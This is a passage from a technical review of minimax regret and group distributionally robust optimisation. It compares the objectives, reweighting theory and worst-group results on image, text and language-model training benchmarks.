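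The predictor $x_1 + x_2$ minimises the largest regret, because its coefficient on $x_2$ is midway between −4 and 6. Its regret is 25 at both extremes, but at $\eta = -4$ always predicting zero has a squared error of 17. Maximising the smallest explained variance instead gives the predictor $x_1$, which explains one unit of variance in every context but has a regret of up to 36. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prefer the zero baseline because users want to avoid doing worse than a constant prediction. The zero baseline also makes the solution more robust, because adding a context either leaves the coefficients unchanged or shrinks them towards zero, whereas even a rare new context can change the regret solution drastically.

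*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) questions why zero should have a special status. Suppose one input has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1 in one context and −1 in the other. Minimising the largest regret and maximising the smallest explained variance both give a coefficient of 0. If both true coefficients increase by 3, to 4 and 2, the regret solution also increases by 3, to 3, but the explained-variance solution becomes 2. If the input is useless in just one context, the explained-variance solution is zero in every context, however informative the input is elsewhere.

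They also identify when minimising the largest raw loss serves only one context. This happens if the best model for the noisiest context has no higher loss in any other context. Model X meets this condition, since its loss is 0.40 in context 1, the lowest possible there, and 0.38 in context 2. Its loss in context 2 could rise to 0.40 without changing the raw objective.

Using the current product as the baseline, in order to improve on it in every context, can return the current model unchanged. By Theorem 3, if that model already minimises some weighted average of the losses across contexts, setting the constants to its losses makes it a solution again. Meinshausen and Bühlmann warn that if the baseline is the model fitted to the pooled data, the best solution is to keep it.

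### When worst-case regret is small

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proves that minimising the largest loss doesn't ensure small regret. In its example, an outcome is 1 with probability $\mu$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mu$ varies across contexts between 0.5 and 1. The model makes one prediction $f$ for all contexts, and its loss is the squared error. Its expected loss is $f^2 - 2\mu f + \mu$ and its regret is $(f-\mu)^2$.

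| Objective | Prediction | Loss at $\mu=0.5$ | Loss at $\mu=1$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case loss | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 1/4 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 1/16 |

A prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 in every context, even where the outcome is certain. Minimising the largest regret cuts that regret to a quarter of its value, but raises the loss in the noisiest context by 0.0625. Agarwal and Zhang acknowledge that 0.5 is arguably the better prediction when $\mu$ is below 5/8.

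Their alternative, minimax regret optimisation, computes each regret on the training data and minimises the largest. They prove a guarantee for it when losses lie between 0 and 1 and don't change abruptly with the model's output. The test distributions must be reweightings of the training distribution, with no example's weight above some bound $B$, and they consider a finite number of reweightings. With high probability, the regret on every test distribution is then at most

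$$\min_f \max_P \text{Regret}_P(f) + O\!\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and the second term hides factors for the complexity of the model class and the set of distributions. The guarantee is useful only if some available model has small regret everywhere. More data can't help when the contexts genuinely conflict. In the example with 90% and 20%, the best single prediction is 56%, and its regret is still 0.276 in both contexts.

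For squared error and a convex class of functions, the second term can shrink like $B/n$ if we allow the first to grow by a constant factor. Agarwal and Zhang show that the worst-case raw loss can't always converge faster than $1/\sqrt n$, even under the same conditions. Regret is easier to estimate because comparing two models on the same examples cancels much of the noise, as it does with noisy labels. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) also shows that the two objectives differ in linear regression, but its argument applies only to models that predict several quantities at once.

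A bound on regret that holds in every listed context also holds for any mixture of them. Freni and colleagues prove that a model's largest regret over all mixtures of the listed contexts equals its largest regret over the contexts themselves. The lowest achievable loss on a mixture is at least the weighted average of the contexts' lowest losses, so the model's regret on the mixture is at most the weighted average of its regrets on the separate contexts.

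The main practical cost is finding the constants. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, give a three-stage method for convex losses:

1. Train a dedicated model for each of the $K$ contexts, using $T$ examples from each.
2. Estimate each dedicated model's loss on another $T$ examples.
3. Subtract the estimates and play the usual game between the model and the weights, with $T$ more examples from each context.

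This takes $3KT$ examples, three times as many as the game alone. The second stage is optional. Another version trains the dedicated models alongside the shared one, so a solution is available at any time. If every constant is within $\delta$ of its correct value, the selected model's largest regret is at most $2\delta$ above the best possible.

### Dividing as well as subtracting

Subtracting a constant doesn't correct every difference in scale. Suppose someone has flipped a random 30% of the yes-or-no labels in one context. A model with a true error rate of 10% then has a measured error rate of 34%, while a perfect model has 30%. Subtracting the 30% gives a measured regret of 4 percentage points instead of 10. Dividing by 0.4 restores the correct value, but the developer has to know how many labels are wrong.

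*Learning What to Learn* (2025), on designing experiments to complement observational data, divides the error by its best achievable value and minimises the largest ratio. The paper allows for biases of any size, so minimising the worst error or the worst difference would be uninformative or would put removing bias ahead of everything else, even if variance became enormous. Using ratios instead of differences can also reverse a choice between prediction models. Suppose the best achievable losses in two contexts are 0.40 and 0.01. A model with losses of 0.44 and 0.04 has a largest regret of 0.04, compared with 0.06 for a model with losses of 0.46 and 0.02, but its largest ratio is 4 instead of 2. Ratios give the most weight to easy contexts and are undefined when the best achievable loss is zero.

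Agarwal and Zhang's scaled method divides each regret by a factor that is larger for test distributions less like the training data. Each distribution then gets a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover it, so the weakest guarantee no longer applies to all of them. This scaling reduces the influence of poorly covered distributions, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' group-size adjustment increases the influence of small groups. Both respond to estimation error, but the adjustment is meant to protect the worst-off group, while the scaling is meant to keep poorly covered distributions from weakening the guarantees for the rest.

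### The case against regret

Regret depends on models that nobody intends to use. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models, shown here with their small constant set to 0.01:

| Model | Losses | Regrets | Regrets without the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.60 | – |
| $f_2$ | 0.50, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.00, 0.50 |
| $f_3$ | 0.51, 0.40 | 0.51, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.00 |

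Minimising the largest regret selects $f_2$, which is 0.01 better than $f_3$ in context 1 and 0.50 worse in context 2. Minimising the largest loss selects $f_3$, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice. The two rules disagree because of $f_1$, which always fails in context 2 but sets an unrealistic standard in context 1. Without $f_1$, minimising the largest regret also selects $f_3$. Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes it as a well-known property of minimax regret. A developer who trains a better specialist for one context could therefore change which general model minimax regret selects, even if the general models stay the same.

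Kurtz and van Parys (2026) argue in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that minimising regret can also give less protection than ignoring uncertainty. Their example is placing a depot to minimise customers' average squared distance from it. The following numbers are for a simpler version on a straight road. The forecast puts every customer at kilometre 0. In a second scenario every customer is at kilometre 1, and in a third they are spread around kilometre −0.5 with a variance of 4.

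| Depot position | Forecast | Second scenario | Third scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best for the forecast) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.25 |
| 0.25 (smallest worst-case regret) | 0.06 | 0.56 | 4.56 |
| −0.5 (smallest worst-case cost) | 0.25 | 2.25 | 4.00 |

No depot can remove the cost of customers being spread out, so regret excludes it. The depot at 0.25 costs more than the forecast-based one both if the forecast is right and in the worst scenario. It costs less only in the second scenario, which was never the most expensive.

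Kurtz and van Parys consider every distribution within some distance of a forecast. If customers can be anywhere, minimising the largest regret gives the same solution as relying on the forecast alone, whatever the distance. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, find the same for convex quadratic losses, where minimising the largest regret reproduces ERM. This equivalence depends on the distributions surrounding the training distribution evenly, and a list of actual contexts may not do that. For the two parabolas, minimising the largest regret gives $x = 2/3$, while equal weights give 0.8. Kurtz and van Parys also object that regret problems are often computationally intractable, but with a short list of contexts the developer only has to train one extra model per context.

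They propose measuring "adversarial regret" instead. For each possible size of forecast error, they take a decision's worst-case cost and subtract the lowest worst-case cost achievable by a decision-maker who knew that size. They then control this difference for all sizes at once. This has the form of calibrated DRO, with sizes of error in place of contexts. The depot's cost in the third scenario would count in full, minus only the cost that the best robust decision would also incur.

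For the people affected, the most serious objection to regret is that it can be low even when the model performs badly. A speech recogniser that gets 40% of words wrong for one accent has zero regret if no available model does better, but speakers with that accent still can't rely on it. The best achievable loss may also be high because the developer collected too little data. Suppose a dedicated model for a small hospital has a loss of 0.30, when more data would have brought it down to 0.10. A shared model with a loss of 0.32 there appears to have a regret of only 0.02, so training will concentrate on other hospitals. Used this way, regret treats the developer's failure to collect data as if the task were inherently hard. A stated maximum loss of 0.15 would expose the problem, because the dedicated model exceeds it too.

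## Whether low worst-case training loss carries over to new data

During training, thresholds, regrets and raw losses are all measured on the training data. A large neural network can usually bring its training loss close to zero in every context, and the choice of objective then makes little difference. Group DRO has greatly improved test accuracy in the worst context, but mostly when something stopped the network from fitting every training example. Balancing the data often does nearly as well, provided the developer chooses the final model by its accuracy in the worst context on held-out data.

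### Why a perfect fit makes the objectives agree

Losses such as squared error and cross-entropy are never negative, so a model with zero average training loss has zero loss in every context. That model therefore minimises the average, the maximum and every weighted sum of the losses. Subtracting the calibration constants $r_k$ doesn't change this, because no model can bring $L_k - r_k$ below $-r_k$ in any context.

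A nearly perfect average fit also limits the training loss in each context. If the average training loss is $\varepsilon$, a context that supplies a share $p$ of the examples has a training loss of at most $\varepsilon/p$. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images, so their loss is at most 86 times the average. If the average is 0.0001, their loss is below 0.009.

A network can reach this point without learning anything useful about the rare context. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows how in a simulation. Each example has a core feature that reliably indicates the class, a spurious feature that usually does, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The spurious feature has a larger scale, so a linear classifier learns it faster. A classifier trained with ERM relied on the spurious feature for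 most examples and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. New exceptions have different noise, so it got many of them wrong.

### Three datasets, with and without a perfect fit

Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They fine-tuned two standard pretrained models, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, on three datasets:

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group |
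|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word |

In MultiNLI, negation words such as "never" are common in contradictions because of how crowd workers wrote the sentences. A model can therefore learn to treat these words as a sign of contradiction.

With standard settings, both ERM and group DRO classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. The worst-group accuracies on test data were much lower:

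| Training | Objective | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Standard | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Sagawa and colleagues strengthened the penalty on the squared size of the parameters, raising its coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. This kept the networks from fitting every training example. A stronger penalty didn't help on MultiNLI. With the stronger penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was only 35.7% even in training, while group DRO's was 97.5%. Early stopping had a similar effect, and with it group DRO's average test accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ERM's.

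The early-stopping rows exaggerate the benefit of changing the objective, because stopping early made ERM much worse on the two image datasets. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately over a range of penalties and stopping times:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Sampling every group equally | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

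In this fairer comparison, group DRO beat ERM by 28, 41 and 11 points. Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but none on MultiNLI, where it seems to have overemphasised the rare group and harmed performance on the others.

Even with a strong penalty, training loss isn't equally reliable for every group. In the penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group, but by 1.0 point for the largest. The group-size adjustment, $C/\sqrt{n_k}$, is meant to correct for this. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8%. The best value on Waterbirds was $C = 2$. With $C = 4$, the small groups did better but the large ones did worse.

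### Why reweighting may not change the final model

Many different models can fit the training data perfectly. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that, under certain conditions, reweighting does not lead to a better one than ERM does. Their result covers any method that gives each training example a weight at every step and follows the gradient of the weighted loss. The weights can be fixed or can change during training, so this includes ERM itself, equal sampling and group DRO.

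The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared error. Each example's contribution to an update is a multiple of its input. Weighting an example only rescales that contribution, so every update is a linear combination of the training inputs.

Suppose a linear model has three features and two training examples. The first example has input (1, 1, 0) and correct output 3, and the second has input (1, 0, 1) and correct output 0. The parameters (1, 2, −1) and (0, 3, 0) both fit the examples perfectly, but for the new input (0, 1, 1) they predict 1 and 3, respectively. Training that starts from zero can reach only combinations of the two training inputs, and the only combination that fits both examples is (1, 2, −1), which is twice the first input minus the second. Giving the second example a hundred times the weight of the first changes the intermediate parameters, but training still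 ends at (1, 2, −1).

The theorem requires linearly independent inputs, which is possible only if there are at least as many parameters as examples. It also assumes a small enough learning rate and example weights that settle at positive values. An example whose weight went to zero would in effect leave the training set.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models throughout training. If ERM and a reweighting method start from the same parameters, their final outputs on any test input of length at most 1 differ by at most a constant times the width to the power $-1/4$, so making the network 16 times as wide halves the bound.

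A small penalty doesn't help either. If the penalised model's training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$, once the network is wide enough. The penalty therefore has to worsen the training fit noticeably before it can change the outputs much. Zhai and colleagues showed this with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all reached the same parameters with no penalty and with a coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the three methods reached different solutions.

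Classification needs a different argument, because cross-entropy approaches zero only as the parameters grow without limit. The direction in which they grow determines a linear classifier's predictions. Zhai and colleagues prove that under similar conditions this is the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples, so the example weights again have no effect. For wide networks they prove a weaker version, which requires a penalty and covers only test inputs far enough from the boundary.

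The weights lose their effect because cross-entropy loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. When an example is on the correct side of the boundary by a large margin $m$, its loss is about $e^{-m}$. Multiplying this by a weight $w$ gives $e^{-(m - \log w)}$, so a weight of 16 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 2.8. This reduction becomes negligible relative to the margin as the margin grows. If the loss were $1/m^2$ instead, a weight of 16 would have the same effect as dividing the margin by 4, which matters however large the margin gets.

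Losses that fall this slowly are one proposed remedy. In *Contextures*, Zhai (2025) compared the two kinds of loss on the same six images, after rescaling the parameters to length 1. The reweighted models ended about 0.06 away from ERM with cross-entropy, whereas with a slowly falling loss the distance passed 0.22 and was still growing. This shows that the weights can affect the trained model, but not that they improve its performance on new data.

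### How the theorem fits the experiments

Zhai lists three ways a reweighting method can avoid the theorem's conclusion: very strong regularisation, early stopping, or changing the training set. Sagawa and colleagues got their largest gains from the first two. With standard settings, ERM and group DRO scored within a point of each other on CelebA and MultiNLI, as the theorem would suggest.

The Waterbirds result is harder to explain. With standard settings, group DRO was 16.9 points better than ERM, although both networks fitted every training image. This is consistent with the theorem, because ResNet50 has finite width and training stops after a finite time. But it suggests that the objective can influence which perfect fit a real network learns.

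Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong, but point out that these methods did not significantly improve on ERM in large benchmarks of real applications, even with early stopping.

### Balancing the data and choosing the final model

Idrissi and colleagues asked whether anything more complicated than balanced data is necessary. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. For each method and dataset they tried 50 random combinations of training settings, ran each five times, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The worst-group accuracies on test data were:

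| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Sampling classes equally | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Sampling groups equally | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding data to equalise groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

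The fourth method, subsampling, cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. It kept 224 of the 4,795 images on Waterbirds but had the highest accuracy on that dataset. An epoch took an average of 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 minutes with group DRO across the four datasets.

Group DRO's lead in the last column comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI. Only about 7% of its examples contain a negation word, the misleading cue, so the cue is of limited use to the model, yet subsampling discards more than 95% of the data to remove it. Group DRO can instead put moderate extra weight on the groups that need it.

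The ERM row is also surprisingly high, with 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, which are 22 and 32 points above the tuned ERM results of Sagawa and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the batch size, which may explain some of the difference. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists 69.1% and 57.6% for ERM on the same two datasets. These ERM results differ from each other by more than most methods in the table do, so a new method's gain over a published ERM figure is weak evidence that the method is better. For a fair comparison, the developer has to tune both in the same way.

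How the developer chooses the final model matters even more. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. Group DRO then reached only 65.6%, below the 73.5% that ERM reached when chosen by worst-group accuracy. They conclude that group labels are most valuable in the validation set, where a developer needs far fewer of them.

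Average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy because models with similar averages can differ greatly on their worst group. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares several ways of balancing the classes. Discarding data consistently lowered average accuracy, but the other methods changed it only modestly and changed worst-group accuracy much more.

Subsampling also depends less on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only a weak penalty and no early stopping, subsampling lost 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for equal sampling of groups. This agrees with the theorem, since subsampling changes the training set and equal sampling only changes the weights.

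Equal sampling with early stopping is in between. In one pass over Waterbirds, the network sees each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 21 times on average, but only about 29% of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Stopping after that pass is in effect training on a subsample, though with more training the network would eventually see the remaining landbirds.

### Why throwing data away can help

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains why a model can improve with less data. The explanation covers maximum-margin classifiers, which linear models approach when trained with cross-entropy. With a single feature, such a classifier puts its threshold halfway between the closest training examples of the two classes. The threshold therefore depends only on each class's most extreme examples, which tend to be more extreme in a larger class.

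Suppose the majority class has 10,000 examples from a bell curve centred at −4, and the minority class has 100 from one centred at 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The highest majority example is typically at about −0.28, and the lowest minority example at about 1.67. The threshold falls midway between them, near 0.70, which is too close to the minority class, and about 1 in 2,100 new minority examples lands on the wrong side. If the developer keeps only 100 majority examples, the two classes spread about equally far and the threshold is close to 0. At exactly 0, the error would be 1 in 32,000.

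Whether discarding data helps depends on the tails of the distributions. If each class is spread evenly over a fixed interval, 100 examples already come close to its ends, so a larger class hardly reaches further and discarding data makes no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for balanced classes that each contain a large and a small group, where the imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it. Their proofs assume that a linear boundary separates the training data, but their experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA support the explanation.

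### Retraining only the last layer

Another method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a network with ERM and then refits only its last layer on a small balanced dataset, preferably one the network has not seen. It assumes that the network has already learned the useful features but gives the misleading ones too much weight.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) refines this by learning a weight for each example before refitting the last layer. The method's average worst-group accuracy across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments was 1.0 point higher than DFR's. It also outperformed group DRO while using fewer group labels. Weights can matter more here than in the theorem because a single layer trained on fixed features has far fewer parameters than the whole network and may not be able to fit every example.

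Some evidence suggests that group DRO doesn't remove the misleading features either. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) plots the internal representations of trained image classifiers. The images clustered by background with both ERM and group DRO, but by label with the paper's own method. Such plots can be misleading, because they squeeze many dimensions into two.

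A model that still depends on the image background may fail when the mix of examples within a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing the mix of bird species within the minority group of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the existing methods it compares.

How the developer defines the groups also matters. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested group DRO and resampling on images and text, and found that some groupings improved on the baseline while others lowered worst-group accuracy.

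### A test with eight examples per rare group

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several methods when data is very scarce. Their image datasets included tissue slides from two hospitals whose equipment gives the images different colours. In the training data, one hospital's slides mostly show cancer and the other's mostly don't, so a network can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the cancer.

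In eight of the nine settings there were 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight and two from each rare group. The ninth used a larger set of ovarian follicles. Delzer and Bender first trained a network with ERM and then applied each method to it. Besides DFR and group DRO, they tested methods that use explanations of the network's decisions:

- **RR-ClArC** finds a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the misleading feature, and penalises the network for responding to it.
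- **CFKD** generates altered images that change the network's decision. A teacher checks whether the correct answer has changed too, and if it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

With correct group labels, the averages over the nine settings were:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Mean accuracy across groups |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.3% | 64.7% |
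| DFR | 35.8% | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | 48.4% | 71.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 60.5% | 78.9% |
| CFKD | 63.4% | 84.1% |

Group DRO beat DFR on worst-group accuracy in seven of the nine settings, but on mean accuracy across groups in only five. RR-ClArC had higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO in seven settings, and CFKD did in six. Group DRO did best on one version of the tissue slides, with 75.6% compared with 54.9% for RR-ClArC and 36.2% for CFKD.

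This test puts the two older methods, group DRO and DFR, at a disadvantage. Developers normally use group DRO from the start of training, but here it began with a network that already classified every training image correctly in seven of the nine settings. The network's loss was therefore already close to zero, which left little loss to reweight. DFR had no unseen data, so it had to reuse training images that the network had mostly memorised. CFKD had extra information from its teacher, a model that Delzer and Bender had trained on a balanced version of the data to stand in for a human expert.

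The tiny validation sets were a problem for every method that relied on them. With two images from a rare group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that is right 60% of the time has a 36% chance of a perfect score. In one smile-recognition task, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the correct group labels. It reached 40.8% with labels from an automatic method, even though only 20% of the images that method assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to the unreliable choice of the final model.

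## Worst-source objectives in language-model training

Language models seldom reach zero training loss, because several words can usually come next and developers often use each text only once. The choice of objective can therefore still matter, as it does not for image classifiers that fit every training example. In experiments on models with up to 9 billion parameters, shifting training towards the worst source usually raised accuracy on that source by a few percentage points. It is less clear whether the weights on the sources have to keep changing during training, since fixed mixtures sometimes did as well or better.

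### Choosing a pretraining mixture

Pretraining data come from many domains, such as web pages, code and scientific papers, and the developer has to choose their proportions. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used group DRO for this in *DoReMi*. They trained a small reference model, then trained a second small model to minimise its excess loss over the reference in the worst domain. They discarded the second model and used its domain weights, averaged over the run, as the fixed data mixture for a model about 30 times larger. On the Pile, a dataset with 22 domains, the large model had a lower loss in every domain than one trained on the default mixture, and its average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 points higher.

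Later comparisons were less favourable. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that DoReMi beat an equal mixture in only three of six settings. In one of the others, its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was 6.9 points worse. The paper's own method, which adjusts the mixture during training, beat the equal mixture in all six, but by an average of only 0.27 points. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) compared nine baselines and got the best results from UniMax, a simple rule that spreads training as evenly as possible while capping the number of passes through each dataset.

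Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *RegMix-D*, trained models with 1 billion parameters and averaged their scores on 13 tasks. The default data mixture scored 44.8, DoReMi 47.1, and RegMix, which predicts the best mixture from many small training runs, 47.4. A version of RegMix that changes the mixture during training scored 48.4. *Olmix* (2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 3 also chose their mixtures by regression on small runs. A survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), concludes that many methods remain tied to particular models, datasets and scales, which may explain why the rankings vary.

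All these comparisons report averages, so they don't show whether DoReMi protects the worst domain. Its original result doesn't show this either, because every domain improved. The default mixture was inefficient, so the gain didn't require trading one domain against another. The weights also depended on the size of the small model. A model with 280 million parameters assigned 61% of the mixture to Pile-CC, a collection of web text, while a model with 1 billion parameters most increased the share of a different web collection.

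Pretraining domains also differ from the contexts in which people use the model. *GRAPE* (2025) therefore keeps two sets of weights, one for the domains that supply the data and one for the tasks the model should do well on.

### Reaching a floor in every skill

Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, train directly for a threshold requirement. Each skill has a floor, such as cutting its initial loss to a third, and training stops once every skill has reached its floor. After each round, their controller, LogFloor, measures each skill's shortfall $d_k$ and moves its share of the next round towards a value proportional to

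$$q_k\, e^{d_k/\eta}$$

where $q_k$ is a fixed base share and a smaller $\eta$ concentrates training more sharply on the largest shortfall. The log-sum-exp objective weights contexts in the same way, but here a skill that has passed its floor simply has a shortfall of zero.

On five simple reasoning skills, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 56% fewer training tokens with LogFloor than with equal shares. With LogFloor, it reached every floor in all 30 runs, and in 28 of them it also passed on held-out data. These results describe finished models, because training stops when the floors hold. However, they concern how much training it takes to meet the requirement, not whether it can be met. A 12-billion-parameter model trained with equal shares also reached every floor in all eight runs, but used about 825,000 tokens instead of the 500,000 used with LogFloor.

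A fixed mixture can sometimes save nearly as many tokens as a changing schedule. Across six pairs of small and large models, replaying the small model's schedule on the large one saved an average of 51% of the tokens, while a fixed mixture summarising the whole schedule saved 42%. On a set of academic questions, though, both the fixed mixture and the schedule run in reverse lost most of the saving.

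### Difficulty groups in reasoning training

After pretraining, developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems such as maths questions. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a "group" is several answers to one prompt, rather than a set of prompts as in group DRO. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four answers is right and the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

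Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) combine the two in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They sort prompts into ten bins by how often at least one of eight answers was right in recent attempts. A prompt changes bins when its success rate crosses a boundary by a set margin.

Panaganti and colleagues test two methods separately. Prompt-GDRO keeps a smoothed average of each bin's loss and multiplies that bin's advantages by a weight that grows exponentially with the average, up to a cap. It takes larger steps on prompts from high-loss bins rather than drawing them more often. Rollout-GDRO generates more answers per prompt in some bins than in others, while keeping the overall average at four per prompt.

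The method moves answers between bins because some prompts give noisier gradients. If one answer from bin $b$ gives a gradient estimate with variance $v_b$, averaging $n_b$ answers reduces it to about $v_b/n_b$. For a fixed total number of answers, the average variance is lowest when $n_b$ is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. With two equally common bins whose variances are 1 and 9, generating 2 and 6 answers gives an average variance of 1.0, compared with 1.25 for four answers each. This calculation minimises average noise, so it isn't a worst-case argument, despite the method's name.

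Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the share of benchmark problems for which at least one of eight answers was right:

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.74% | 55.68% | 56.14% |
| 4 billion | 56.31% | 63.70% | 62.27% |
| 8 billion | 62.04% | 67.60% | 67.75% |

The gains are 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points, which Panaganti and colleagues report as relative gains of 9% to 13%. They used each run's peak checkpoint, so the scores may overstate what a developer would get by choosing the stopping time in advance. The scores also don't measure the worst bin. On AIME, the benchmark with the lowest accuracy for every model, the share of correct answers rose by only 1.3 to 2.7 points. A small study on the MATH dataset reports worst-group accuracy, which was 33.9% with GRPO,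 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

A worst-case guarantee is hard to interpret when prompts move between bins during training. The lowest bin contains the prompts that the model answers correctly in less than 10% of attempts. If training raises a prompt's success rate above that cutoff, the prompt leaves the bin. Training can therefore empty the bin, but it can't raise the bin's success rate much above 10%.

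The loss that sets the weights also doesn't measure the error rate. A prompt's advantages average to zero, so until the model has changed from the version that generated the answers, the loss is only a penalty for moving away from the original model. If all the answers to a prompt are wrong, every advantage is zero, and a larger weight has no effect on the reward part of the update. In the run that Panaganti and colleagues highlight, the weight shifted towards bins with success rates of 60% to 90%. The method therefore acts more like a curriculum of problems the model is ready to learn than like training on the worst group.

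### Tracking a worst source that keeps changing

Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, measure how well a training run controls whichever source is worst at each moment. Their dynamic minimax regret over $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_k L_k(\theta_t) \;-\; T\,\min_\theta \max_k L_k(\theta)$$

Dynamic regret compares a whole training run with the best single model, unlike a model's regret in one context. Earlier analyses averaged each source's loss over the run before taking the maximum, which can hide large swings. Suppose training alternates between models A and C from the three-model example, with losses of (0.10, 0.70) and (0.70, 0.10). Each context's average loss is 0.40, so the run beats the best single model, B, by the earlier measure, since B's loss is 0.45 in both contexts. But the worst loss at every step is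 0.70, so the dynamic regret is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25 per step.

At each step the sampler sees only the loss on the source it has just used, so its information about the others grows stale. It therefore gives each source a score,

$$\hat\mu_k + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln H}{N_k}}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

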